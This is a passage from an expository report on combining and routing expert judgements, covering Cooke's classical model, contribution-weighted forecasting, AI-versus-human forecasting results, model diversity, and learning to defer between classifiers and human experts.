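Any method that chooses weights to fit the seeds will look good on those seeds, so the pool must be tested on other questions. True answers to the real questions are rarely available, because analysts turn to experts for quantities that nobody can measure. Only two of the 45 studies completed by 2006 ever produced observations of those quantities. Researchers therefore set the weights with some of the seeds and test the pool on the rest.

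Cooke and colleagues tested performance weighting on 49 studies from after 2006, with a total of 530 experts and 580 seed questions. They used 80% of each study's seeds to set the weights and tested on the other 20%. For a study with ten seeds, they set the weights on eight and tested on two, and repeated this for all 45 ways of choosing the two. Performance weighting had a higher average combined score than equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of at least 42 wins would be about two in ten million.

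This success came from narrower answers. Performance-weighted pools had a mean statistical accuracy of 0.43 on the held-out seeds, against 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated judge would average about 0.5, so neither figure is bad. In the 2017 paper, which covered 33 of the studies, performance weighting had about twice the information score of equal weighting, which corresponds to ranges roughly half as wide. Whether narrower ranges are worth the lower accuracy depends on the use, and someone planning a sea wall may prefer the wider ones.

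The gain also depends on having at least one good expert. Performance weighting's combined score on the held-out seeds was typically 2.1 times that of equal weighting if the best expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.5, but only 1.2 times otherwise. In the San Diego study, performance weights beat equal weights on the seeds that set them, but did worse on held-out seeds however the researchers divided the questions. Colson and Cooke's code, which Cooke and colleagues also used, handles only fixed weights, so these results don't show how item-specific weights perform on new questions.

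Cooke and colleagues also tested whether experts differ consistently or whether some just did better by chance. For each question, they randomly reassigned the panel's answers to made-up experts, using each answer once. This scrambling removes any lasting difference between experts but leaves the equally weighted pool unchanged. They repeated it 1,000 times per study and compared the scrambled panels with the real one.

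If differences between experts were only noise, the real panel's average accuracy should have exceeded that of 95% of its scrambled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. The researchers estimate that noise could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels. In those panels, there may be no real differences in performance on which to base weights.

They go too far in regarding this as stronger evidence against equal weighting than the held-out seeds provide. Performance weights help only if experts differ and the analyst can also measure the differences with ten or fifteen questions.

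### Objections and replies

In 2008, Robert Clemen asked whether performance weighting would work on new data. According to Colson and Cooke, he removed one seed at a time, recalculated the weights and tested the pool on the missing seed. Performance weighting outperformed equal weighting in 9 of 14 studies, but a result at least that good would occur by chance about one time in five.

Cooke replied that removing one seed at a time is biased against performance weighting, and gave an example with coin tosses. One expert says heads has an 80% chance and the other says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails they deserve equal weights, and the pool gives heads 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one. The pool then gives heads 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%, which leaves only 32% for the tail it has to predict. Removing a head causes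 the opposite error. Over ten tosses, the pool's probability for the actual results is about 100 times lower than it would be with equal weights.

The bias is real, but it is usually smaller than in this example, where the two experts disagree so neatly. Later studies gave mixed results. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weighting in 28 studies and no significant difference when they expanded the set to 40, but their scores differed considerably from those of the standard software. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani then tried every possible division of the seeds in 62 studies, and performance weighting did better in 45.

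Much of the favourable evidence comes from Cooke and co-authors and uses the model's own combined score. One result from Eggstaff and colleagues is less open to that complaint because it measures closeness to the true value, which the model doesn't reward. The median of the performance-weighted pool was closer than that of the equally weighted pool in 74% of 75 million predictions. These predictions overlap heavily, so their number means little, but the result clearly favours performance weighting. Clemen's objection was fair in 2008, but later results have mostly answered it for the average study.

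*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* notes that critics have also faulted statistical accuracy for not being a proper scoring rule, one under which judges get their best expected score by stating what they believe. With ten seeds, for example, a judge who states honest 90% ranges should expect about one miss, but the highest score goes to a judge with two, one above the stated range and one below. Nane and Cooke reply that the combined score with a cut-off is proper in the long run, as the number of seeds grows.

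They also defend scoring a whole set of answers together. If an expert gives heads a 50% chance on each of 100 tosses, the Brier score is 0.25 whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times. Statistical accuracy would distinguish the two cases. The reply is sound for a long series of questions, but ten seed questions are far too few to count as one.

The same critics object that the weights depend too much on which seeds the analyst chooses. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, point out that one extra miss in 13 seeds cuts the score from 0.93 to 0.53. A correct answer can also lower the score, because a true value exactly equal to the judge's median counts as falling into the bin below it. A judge who got nine medians out of ten exactly right could score about 0.003.

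Such changes matter a lot when the leading judges are close in accuracy, but little when one judge is hundreds of times as accurate as another. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights in a 2018 ice-sheet study using every possible set of 13 of its 16 seeds. Eight of the 20 experts received weight at least once, and seven of those eight received no weight in some recalculations and all of it in others. They conclude that their tests support the method but not any particular set of weights. More seeds would help, although seeds that share a cause add less information than the same number of independent ones. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seeds instead of the original eight to ten.

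The effort the method takes is a harder objection to answer. Someone has to find suitable seed questions, interview the experts and understand the statistics. Cooke and colleagues think that writing clear questions takes most of the time and is necessary anyway, and that qualified analysts are the scarcest resource. Hemming and colleagues needed seed questions about the Great Barrier Reef whose answers would arrive within three to six months, and found these hard to write even though scientists monitor the reef closely.

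Their study also gives reason to be more cautious about the benefits. The 58 participants worked in eight groups and answered 13 questions about future conditions on the reef. The median combined score across groups was 0.41 with equal weights, 0.50 with optimised fixed weights and 0.60 with optimised item-specific weights. Statistical accuracy was the same for all three, so the whole improvement came from more concentrated answers.

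Hemming and colleagues tested the pools only on the seeds that set the weights, which biases the comparison in favor of performance weighting. They stress that improvement isn't guaranteed in any given case. An analyst who has already collected seeds can compare both pools and use equal weights if performance weights don't help. For a small decision, it may be sensible to use equal weights without collecting seeds.

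### What is missing for yes-or-no decisions

The classical model suits cases where the answer is a number, such as how many days a patient will stay in hospital. A yes-or-no answer, such as whether a mole is cancerous, has no 5% or 95% quantile, so it can't be sorted into the model's four bins.

Cooke's original book proposes a version for events, in which judges state probabilities and the analyst compares these with how often the events happen. Hanea and Nane say that it has seen little use, is missing from the standard software and needs many more seeds. Ten cases are too few to reliably distinguish 80% competence from 90%, because someone who is right 80% of the time will get at least nine of ten right about 38% of the time. Researchers have adapted the classical model to panels of language models, which, unlike a dermatologist, can easily answer more seeds.

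The model scores judges on how well they know their own uncertainty, but routing depends on predicting who will be right. More seeds wouldn't solve this deeper problem. Nane and Cooke give an example in which two forecasters each predict rain on 1,000 days, using ten probabilities from 5% to 95% for 100 days each. The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated. When the second gives a probability below 50%, it rains on 1 of the 100 days with that probability, and when the second gives one above 50%, it rains on 99 of the 100.

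The second forecaster's stated probabilities are badly wrong, but their Brier score is better, at about 0.09 against the first forecaster's 0.17. Nane and Cooke present this as a weakness of the Brier score. For someone who only has to decide whether to carry an umbrella, however, the forecaster with the better Brier score is the right one to use. Acting on whether the forecaster considers rain more likely than not gives the right answer on 750 days with the first forecaster and 990 with the second. A rule that put statistical accuracy first would favor the first forecaster, who is wrong 25 times as often.

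For quantities too, the skills are only weakly related. Across the 49 studies, Nane and Cooke found a rank correlation of −0.25 between experts' statistical accuracy and the percentage error of their medians. A clinic that weighted its judges by statistical accuracy might therefore favor a doctor who states uncertainty well over a colleague who makes fewer mistakes.

Finally, a single accuracy score per judge doesn't show how competence varies from case to case. Nane and Cooke examined where the true values fell within each expert's distributions in the 2018 ice-sheet study. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variation, because nearly all the experts erred in the same direction on some questions. Consistent differences between experts explained less than 2%. The remaining 43% mixed noise with differences between experts that changed from one question to the next. Any gains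 from routing must come from this remaining variation, which the classical model's accuracy score averages out.

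## Weighting a judge by what it adds to the others

The classical model scores each judge alone. Someone who already has one good judge needs to know how much a second would improve the answers, and the second judge's own accuracy is a poor guide to that. A second dermatologist who misses the same melanomas as the first adds little, even if both miss very few.

Suppose a doctor predicts how long patients will stay in hospital and is typically off by 4 days. The hospital can average the doctor's predictions with those of one of two AI systems. System X is also typically off by 4 days, and its errors largely coincide with the doctor's (a correlation of 0.9). System Y is typically off by 5 days, but its errors are unrelated to the doctor's. For two judges who don't err consistently in one direction, Huang, Broomell and Golman, in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, give a formula for the best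 weights. It makes the second judge's weight

w₂ = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two judges' typical errors (their standard deviations) and ρ is the correlation between the errors. System X gets half the weight and reduces the typical error only from 4 days to 3.9. System Y gets 39% of the weight and reduces it to 3.1, although it is the less accurate system.

Under this formula, a less accurate judge gets a positive weight as long as ρ is below σ₁/σ₂, which is 0.8 for system Y. If Y's errors had a 0.9 correlation with the doctor's, its best weight would be −40%. The two would tend to err in the same direction, with Y erring further, so the average should move from the doctor's answer away from Y's.

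This approach requires many more estimates as the number of judges grows. Twenty judges have 190 pairwise correlations, and a short record doesn't have enough data to estimate them precisely. A simpler method is to remove one judge at a time and see how the average changes.

### The contribution score

Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, start from the plain average of the crowd's probabilities. For yes-or-no questions, they score it as 100 minus 100 times its Brier score, so a perfect forecast gets 100 and a forecast of 50% always gets 75. If S is the crowd's score on a question and S₋ⱼ is its score without judge j, then

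contribution of j = average of (S − S₋ⱼ)

over the questions that j answered. In their *contribution-weighted model*, judges with a zero or negative contribution get no weight, and the others get weights in proportion to their contributions.

Suppose three judges forecast two events, both of which then happen.

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Own score | Crowd's score without this judge | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
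| Judge A | 40% | 90% | 81.5 | 80.38 | 3.62 |
| Judge B | 50% | 60% | 79.5 | 85.88 | −1.88 |
| Judge C | 90% | 30% | 75.0 | 81.75 | 2.25 |
| Average of all three | 60% | 60% | 84.0 | | |

Judge C scores no better than someone who always says 50%, but C did well on the event that A got wrong. Judge B is more accurate than C, yet the crowd does better without B. The model drops B and gives A 62% of the weight and C 38%. The weighted forecasts are 59% and 67%, which score 86.2. This is better than the plain average or any single judge, but it was measured on the same two events used to set the weights.

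### Tests on volunteers and professional forecasters

Budescu and Chen's first data came from a website where volunteers gave probabilities for current events in subjects including politics, business and military affairs. By January 2012, 1,233 judges had made forecasts on 104 events. The main analysis used the 420 judges who had answered at least ten questions, and it predicted each event using weights calculated from the other 103 events.

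Equal weights scored 83.7 on average and contribution weights scored 88.3, closing 28% of the gap to a perfect score. Equal weights for only the judges with positive contributions scored 86.5, so about 60% of the improvement came from excluding the other judges. Weights based on each judge's own past score did worse than equal weights, scoring 77.4 on average, or 80.1 with only the best judges.

Budescu and Chen attribute this to the high correlation between judges' forecasts. On many events nearly everyone does well or nearly everyone does badly, so a judge's own score is a poor measure of skill. The volunteers also chose their own questions, so someone who picked easy ones would look skilled. Measuring a judge's contribution means comparing the judge with the crowd on the same questions, which largely removes this distortion.

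The size of the gain depends on the scoring rule. With a logarithmic score, contribution weights closed only 7% of the gap. But the gain seems to come from lasting differences between judges. In *Identifying expertise and using it to extract the Wisdom of the Crowds*, an earlier draft of the paper, Budescu and Chen replaced the real forecasts with random ones that had the same average and spread for each event. This roughly preserved the crowd's level of knowledge but spread it randomly across the judges. Contribution weights then scored 81.2, no better than the 81.4 for equal weights.

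They then predicted 90 later events one at a time, updating the weights after each outcome. Contribution weights scored higher on 71 of the 90, with an average of 87.9 against 83.6. But on the 16 economic events, they scored 78.6 against 83.7 for equal weights.

The second study used professional economists' forecasts of European inflation and growth, which the European Central Bank collected every quarter from 1999 to 2011. Each economist spread probabilities over seven ranges, and someone who gave all seven the same probability would have scored 57.15. For inflation, equal weights scored 57.9 and contribution weights 61.0. For growth, both methods scored below 57.15, so there was little knowledge for any weights to extract. Of the economists, 41% had a positive contribution on only one of the two subjects. A clinic or bank with enough records should therefore calculate contributions separately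 for each kind of case.

For inflation, the plain average of the six economists with the highest past contributions did best. It scored 62.6, slightly better than the weighted forecast of all positive contributors, which drew on about 36 people. Using fewer than three economists gave a worse result than averaging everyone. Budescu and Chen chose six by comparing results for every group size, so the best size for a new panel could well be different.

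*Validating the Contribution-Weighted Model* (Chen, Budescu and colleagues, 2016) tested the method again on a large geopolitical forecasting tournament. The method did better when judges were trained in probability or worked in teams. It still performed well early, midway and late in the forecasting period, when judges were removed at random, when records of past performance were shorter, and when the researchers added hypothetical judges who forecast maliciously. The project's slides, *Good Judgment Project and the Contribution Weighted Model* (Chen, Lakshmikanth and colleagues), cover eight groups of forecasters over two years. Contribution weights beat equal weights in all eight, closing 48–64% of the gap to a perfect score in the first year and 10–38% in the second.

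They also beat accuracy-based weights in all eight groups, though in one by only 2% of the remaining gap. Accuracy-based weights beat equal weights in seven of the eight. So the poor results of accuracy-based weights among the website's volunteers were unusual, and using a judge's own record is still much better than ignoring it.

The length of record the method needs depends on how much the judges differ. Huang and colleagues compared contribution weights with equal weights on a later version of the central bank's data, using eight or nine economists with long records. Fewer than 32 past forecasts per economist were enough to trust the contribution weights for inflation, but unemployment required about 40. Ten or fifteen seed questions, as in the classical model, would probably be too few.

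### Replacement advantage and combination value

Often the choice is simpler because a forecast already exists, from a market, a crowd or a statistical model, and someone only has to decide what to do with an AI system's forecast of the same event. Tiwari and colleagues distinguish two ways the AI system could help. Its *replacement advantage* is the reduction in the Brier score from using its forecast instead of the existing one. Its *combination value* is the added value from their experiment with visible forecasts, which is the largest reduction in the score from moving every existing forecast the same fraction of the way toward the AI system's.

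A router that sends each case to a single judge depends on replacement advantage, while a system that merges answers depends on combination value, which can be positive even if the AI is clearly the worse forecaster.

The algebra is short. Let g be the existing forecast, f the AI system's forecast and y the outcome. The existing error is e = g − y and the disagreement is d = f − g. If the AI system gets weight w, the new forecast is g + wd and its error is e + wd. The squared error is e² + 2wde + w²d², so on average

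new Brier score = old Brier score + 2wM + w²A

where M is the average of d × e and A is the average of d². M is negative if the AI system tends to be lower than the existing forecast when that forecast is too high, and higher when it is too low. The expression is smallest at

w = −M/A

and the improvement at that weight is M²/A.

Suppose M = −0.002 and A = 0.02, so the two forecasts typically differ by about 14 percentage points. The best weight (w) on the AI system's forecast is 0.1, which improves the Brier score by 0.000004/0.02 = 0.0002. If the existing forecast is 70% and the AI system's is 50%, the combined forecast should be 68%. Replacing the existing forecast (w = 1) would make the Brier score worse by 0.016. A plain average of the two (w = 0.5) would make it worse by 0.003, as would any weight above 0.2 to some degree. Equal weighting is a safe default for combining many similar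 judges, but a bad one for adding a much weaker forecast to a strong one.

The same formula gives Budescu and Chen's contribution score. Adding one judge to a plain average of the others gives that judge a weight of 1/n, where n is the new size of the crowd. The contribution score is therefore the improvement at w = 1/n, multiplied by 100 to fit their scale. Combination value measures what the judge could add at the best weight rather than at this fixed, usually small one.

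If the two forecasters are equally accurate, the replacement advantage is zero, the best weight is one half, and the improvement is A/4, so the benefit of combining them depends only on how much they disagree. If their forecasts typically differed by 10 percentage points, the improvement would be 0.0025.

### The competence gate

M and A are averages over all possible questions of a certain kind, so in practice someone has to estimate them from past outcomes. Tiwari and colleagues built a *competence gate* that does this separately for each source of existing forecasts. Its five inputs for each question are the existing forecast and the forecasts of four language models. The weights on these inputs sum to 1, and some can be negative.

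The formula also gives the gain from using a separate weight for each source. Suppose half the questions come from a busy market, where the best weight on the AI system is 0, and half from a small crowd, where it is 0.2, with A = 0.02 in both. The best shared weight is 0.1. Separate weights improve on it by A times the squared distance between each source's best weight and the shared one, or 0.02 × 0.1² = 0.0002. Separate weights are never worse than a shared one if the best weights are known, but they can easily be worse when estimated from a few questions.

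The gate deals with this by *shrinkage*. It fits one set of global weights on all resolved questions and another on the n resolved questions from the same source. The source's own weights then count for n/(n + 50) of the result, and the global weights for the rest. A source's own weights count for 17% with 10 questions, half with 50, and 90% with 450. If a model's global weight is 0.1 and its weight from a source with 50 questions is 0.3, the gate uses 0.2. The researchers chose the number 50, but results changed little when they tried values from 10 to 200.

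The gate returns the existing forecast unchanged until it has 150 resolved questions in total. After that, it uses the global weights for any source without a record of its own. The gate then recalibrates the combined forecast on past results. At every step it uses only outcomes available at the time of the forecast.

### How much the gate gained

Recalibration alone can improve a forecast, so Tiwari and colleagues compared the gate with a recalibrated version of the existing forecast. Over the 4,974 questions, the recalibrated forecast had a Brier score of 0.0757. The best language model alone scored 0.0946, which is 24.94% worse, and the best pool of models without the existing forecast was 15% worse. A router that had to choose one forecaster for every question would therefore not have used the models. But the gate scored 0.0732, which is 3.35% better than the recalibrated forecast (95%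 confidence interval 1.80–4.90%).

The improvement varied a good deal by source.

| Source of the existing forecast | Questions | Existing forecast | Gate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INFER, a forecasting crowd | 601 | 0.0716 | 0.0668 | 6.7% |
| Crowd questions from the ForecastBench test | 912 | 0.0582 | 0.0552 | 5.2% |
| Manifold, a prediction market | 1,037 | 0.0731 | 0.0694 | 5.1% |
| Statistical forecasts of US economic data | 214 | 0.1678 | 0.1600 | 4.7% |
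| Polymarket, a prediction market | 1,904 | 0.0601 | 0.0597 | 0.6% |

The small gain on Polymarket could be due to chance, as could those on the four remaining sources, which had 306 questions between them.

The models also added less where more people had taken part. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the market and crowd questions by participation within each source. The models' combined weight averaged 0.20 in the quarter with the least participation and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. In a separate test on later questions, the improvement from adding the models' average forecast fell from 0.0020 to 0.0001 over the same range. A likely reason is that a large crowd's forecast already includes most of the information in the models' forecasts, though the busier questions may differ in other ways.

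Source-specific weights helped less than one might expect from these differences. Global weights with the same recalibration scored 0.0743, so separate weights improved the score by only 0.00109 (confidence interval 0.0003 to 0.0019). That is about two-fifths of the total gain and barely above 0.001, which the researchers had set in advance as the smallest improvement of practical interest. More flexible methods, which could also account for how far ahead the event was and how much the models disagreed, did not significantly outperform the gate. Someone with a short record could therefore start with global weights and lose little accuracy.

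The test on held-out questions was inconclusive. On 1,173 questions from 26 February 2026 onwards, the gate improved the Brier score by 0.0023, close to the earlier 0.0025, but the confidence interval runs from −0.0004 to 0.0049, which includes zero. Many of the questions concerned the same events, so the test covered only 947 separate events, and the researchers estimate that they would have needed about 1,800. The main result is worth taking seriously but still needs confirmation on new questions.

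The models were also weak by current standards. All four were openly available, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, and none could search for news. A model without search has to forecast next month's events from training data that may be a year old or more. It is impressive that such models could improve on a market or a crowd at all, and the results probably understate what a modern system could add.

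### How the strongest AI forecasters compare with people

The best AI systems are now about as accurate as expert crowds. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. In the individual ranking, professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten.

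Results from other competitions are similar. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) reports that several AI systems on that benchmark were statistically indistinguishable from the median forecast of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup in late August. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

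The ForecastBench result is the weaker one, because the superforecasters last made forecasts for it in 2024. The institute covers the time since then with a statistical extrapolation, which it admits becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has an interest here, since it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair. It doesn't apply to Wilson's comparison, in which people and bots forecast in the same season.

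If an AI system is as accurate as a team's existing expert crowd, it should get about half the weight, and the gain from combining the two depends on how often they disagree. Tiwari and colleagues' models warranted only a small weight because they were much less accurate than the existing forecasts.

Liquid markets, where many people trade, are harder to improve on. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, tested a system with extensive news search on 1,610 questions from such markets. Its Brier score was worse than the market's (0.126 against 0.111), but a combination of the two beat the market alone. But Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, found across 25 rounds of ForecastBench between 2024 and 2026 that the information leading models added to a liquid market's price stayed near zero and didn't rise as models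 grew. Superforecasters added over ten times as much in the one round with human data.

These findings conflict less than the titles suggest. Alur and colleagues' system uses many search agents and a supervisor that settles their differences, so it can find news that a plain model would miss. Tiwari and colleagues' result for Polymarket also fits the pessimistic view. An AI system is likely to add little to a busy market and more to a small crowd or a simple statistical model.

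### AI models that make the same mistakes

A team could also add several AI systems instead of one. This helps only if they disagree, as a standard identity for averages shows:

squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance from the average

Suppose two models forecast 60% and 80% for an event that happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The average of their forecasts, 70%, has a squared error of 0.09. The difference of 0.01 is the squared distance of each forecast from 70%. If both models had forecast 70%, averaging would not have reduced the error.

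Leading models disagree less than one might hope. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a smaller model that the researchers had trained for forecasting. All five had access to search results and forecast the answers to 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. Gemini, GPT-5 and Kimi made very similar forecasts, while Grok and the smaller model differed more from the rest.

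The researchers then tried all 101 ways of choosing five forecasts from these models, with at most three from any one. The best team had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. For each model, they measured how much worse the best team without it would be. This resembles a contribution score, except that the other members can change when a model is removed. On a scale where a constant 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, removing Grok, which was only third in accuracy on its own, lowered the score by about 1.7 points. Removing the specially trained model lowered it by about 0.6, and removing either Gemini or GPT-5 lowered it by less than 0.1.

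The exact figures are uncertain. The researchers chose the best team using the same 113 questions they scored it on, and they give no confidence intervals. They also work for Mantic, a company that enters AI forecasters in tournaments. But the pattern is what would be expected from the identity when models are about equally accurate.

Diversity doesn't make up for poor accuracy, though. In Wilson's comparison, the team of the ten best bots trailed the professionals by 0.26 points, while a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08.

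Near-identical models also distort contribution weights. Suppose models A and B always give the same forecast. On three questions out of four, they assign the right answer a probability of 90% and model C assigns it 60%. On the fourth, A and B assign it 30% and C assigns it 60%. The plain average of the three forecasts scores 88. Removing either A or B lowers the score only to 87.75, because the other still supplies the same forecast, while removing C lowers it to 87. C's contribution is therefore four times as large as A's or B's, so C gets two-thirds of the weight. The weighted forecast scores 87, a point worse than the plain average.

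One duplicate matters little in a crowd of hundreds, but a clinic or a bank may have only two or three AI systems, possibly built on the same underlying model. It should treat close copies as one judge by averaging their answers before calculating contributions. Similarly, losing either Gemini or GPT-5 did little harm, but each could largely replace the other, so this result doesn't show that a team could do without both.

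## Estimating who is more likely to be right on a single case

A clinic may know that its dermatologist is right on 80% of photographs without knowing how likely she is to be right about a particular pale mole. The router needs that case-specific probability. The only evidence for it comes from other photographs that resemble this one, and someone has to decide which similarities matter.

### Broad groups and narrow groups

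This is the *reference-class problem*. The mole belongs to many groups, such as all photographs, pale moles, pale moles on the back, and pale moles on the backs of women over sixty. The dermatologist may have a different success rate in each.

An average over a broad group of cases hides differences within the group. If a dermatologist was right on 320 of 400 photographs, her accuracy on that mix of cases probably lies between 76% and 84%. That estimate is fairly precise, but her accuracy on pale moles could be quite different. A narrower group has fewer examples, so the estimate is less precise. If she was right on 10 of the 16 pale moles in the set, her accuracy on them could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 82%, so these results don't show that she finds them harder. Comparing two judges also takes a lot of data. If a classifier is right on 85% of some type of case and the dermatologist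 on 75%, and their errors are independent, the clinic needs about 250 cases of that type for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Nalisnick and colleagues describe the choice with a grouping function, which assigns every case to a group. An estimate is calibrated with respect to a grouping if it equals the judge's average success rate within each group. The judge's overall average is therefore calibrated when there is only one group, but when every distinguishable case is its own group, an estimate is calibrated only if it equals the judge's true probability of success on each case.

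A clinic can also combine the success rates for a narrow and a broad group of cases, using the shrinkage that Tiwari and colleagues applied to their weights. With their constant of 50, the dermatologist's 62.5% success rate on the 16 pale moles would get a weight of 16/(16 + 50), or 24%, and her overall rate of 80% would get the rest. Her estimated success rate on pale moles would then be about 76%.

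### Weights by subject

For exam questions, the subject is an obvious way to group cases. Zheng and Zhang, in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, give each language model a separate weight in each subject. The models answer multiple-choice questions by stating a probability for every option. A model's score in a subject is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct option:

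sᵢ = average of ln pᵢ(correct option) over the seed questions in that subject

and its weight is

wᵢ = exp(τsᵢ) / Σ exp(τsⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the models. The number τ sets how strongly the weights favour the best scorers. At τ = 0 all weights are equal, and the main experiments use τ = 1. The system then averages the models' probabilities with these weights and picks the option with the highest result.

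With τ = 1, a model's weight is proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct options. Suppose two models each get three out of four seeds right. The first gives the correct option 80% on the three it gets right and 30% on the one it gets wrong. The second gives it 99% on the three it gets right and 1% on the one it gets wrong. Their geometric means are 0.63 and 0.31, so the first, more cautious model gets two-thirds of the weight, although both have the same accuracy.

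Zheng and Zhang call this "Cooke weighting", but it differs a good deal from the classical model. It has no p-value, separate information score or cut-off. The log score is a proper scoring rule that works on one question at a time, so it suits multiple-choice answers, unlike the classical model's quantiles. The weights are also much flatter. The classical model can give one judge over 99% of the weight, whereas here models with geometric means of 0.9 and 0.6 would split it 60 to 40.

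The researchers tested the method on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, and on the harder MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options. They used 20% of the questions in each subject as seeds. One panel had three strong models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4), and the other added four models of varying quality. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the remaining questions.

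| Method | 3 models, MMLU | 3 models, MMLU-Pro | 7 models, MMLU | 7 models, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 93.75 | 87.77 | 93.50 | 87.97 |
| Majority vote | 94.19 | 86.99 | 92.27 | 84.22 |
| Equal average | 93.86 | 86.02 | 92.10 | 83.81 |
| One weight per model | 94.17 | 86.86 | 93.27 | 86.99 |
| Separate weights by subject | 94.04 | 88.03 | 94.27 | 87.78 |

Weighting barely matters for three similar models on MMLU, where subject weights do slightly worse than a majority vote. It helps with the mixed panel because a plain majority vote counts weak models as much as strong ones. But on MMLU-Pro, the seven weighted models are still slightly less accurate than Claude alone. Using the seeds only to find the best model, then asking just that model, would have worked about as well with a seventh of the effort.

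Combining did reduce confident errors. On MMLU-Pro, Claude gave a wrong answer with more than 70% confidence on 3.29% of questions, compared with 1.82% for the subject-weighted panel. The reduction came from averaging rather than from the weights, since the equal average made such errors on only 1.76% of questions.

As the reference-class problem would suggest, weighting each model separately by subject helps only when there are enough seeds. With five seeds per subject, accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 85.85% with subject weights and 86.52% with one weight per model. With fifty, the figures were 87.42% and 86.78%, respectively. A team with a handful of seeds per subject should therefore pool them across subjects.

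Subject weights did best on panels with deliberately bad judges. Zheng and Zhang first added artificial judges that answered at random, always chose the same option, or were confidently wrong. Majority votes and equal averages got steadily worse as the number of bad judges grew. Weighted panels declined much less, but one weight per model was nearly as good as separate weights for each subject, because these judges were bad at everything.

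The researchers then combined the three real models with five artificial judges that were reliable except in economics, where they were confidently wrong. On economics questions, an equal average got 67.4% right, one weight per model got 84.7% and subject weights got 88.9%. In another panel, the five artificial judges were specialists in biology, business or economics and unreliable elsewhere. Subject weights got 94.2% right overall, against 89.4% with one weight per model. These panels show that the method can find strengths and weaknesses that are extreme and follow subject lines. Real differences are usually milder, and on the panel of seven real models, subject weights gained only about a percentage point over one weight per model.

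### The optimal deferral rule

Routing by subject relies on groups that somebody defined in advance. A trained router can instead use the content of each case to predict which judge is likely to be right.

Let x be everything the router can see about a case, and let ηₖ be the probability, given x, that the correct answer is k. The best answer an AI system can give is the one with the highest ηₖ, and it will be wrong with probability 1 − max ηₖ. Let α be the probability, also given x, that the human is right. Deferring leads to an error with probability 1 − α. The router decides each case separately, so it makes the fewest errors overall by choosing the smaller of these two probabilities every time:

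defer if α > max ηₖ

Suppose a classifier assigns probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to three possible diagnoses, and these probabilities are correct. If the dermatologist is right on 60% of such cases, the case should go to her. If she is right on only 45%, the classifier should keep it, even though its top diagnosis has only a 50% chance of being right.

This rule grew out of work on abstention. In 1957 C. K. Chow, who was studying machines that read printed characters, worked out when such a machine should refuse to answer. Under his rule, now called *Chow's rule*, the machine abstains if its chance of error exceeds a fixed penalty for abstaining. Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) point out in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* that this is the deferral rule for an expert with the same known accuracy on every case. For example, a penalty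 of 0.2 corresponds to a human who is always 80% likely to be right. Madras and colleagues replaced the fixed penalty with the human's own error and proved that the two methods coincide if that error is constant.

*Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2019 method by Raghu and colleagues, who trained a classifier, trained a second model to predict the human's errors, and gave each case to the human or the classifier, whichever was less likely to be wrong. This is still the natural baseline. A clinic that buys a finished AI system has to do something similar because it can't retrain the classifier. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) calls this a two-stage approach, whereas single-stage methods train the classifier and the router together.

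### Training the classifier and the router together

Joint training can produce a classifier that is worse on its own but more useful beside the human. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give an example with two groups of patients and a classifier that can only separate positive from negative cases with a straight line. No straight line works for the larger group, but the human classifies those patients perfectly. In the smaller group, a straight line would separate the cases almost perfectly. A classifier trained on all the patients does badly on both groups. If it is fitted only to the smaller group and the human handles the larger one, the pair makes hardly any errors.

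To train such a pair, one would like to minimise the number of errors directly. But that number jumps from one whole value to the next as the network's settings change, so there is no slope for the training to follow. Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smooth *surrogate loss*. Their network produces one score for each possible answer and one extra score for deferring. The *softmax* function turns these scores into positive numbers p that add up to 1, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the total. On each training case, the loss is

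loss = −ln p(correct answer) − [1 if the human was right, otherwise 0] × ln p(defer)

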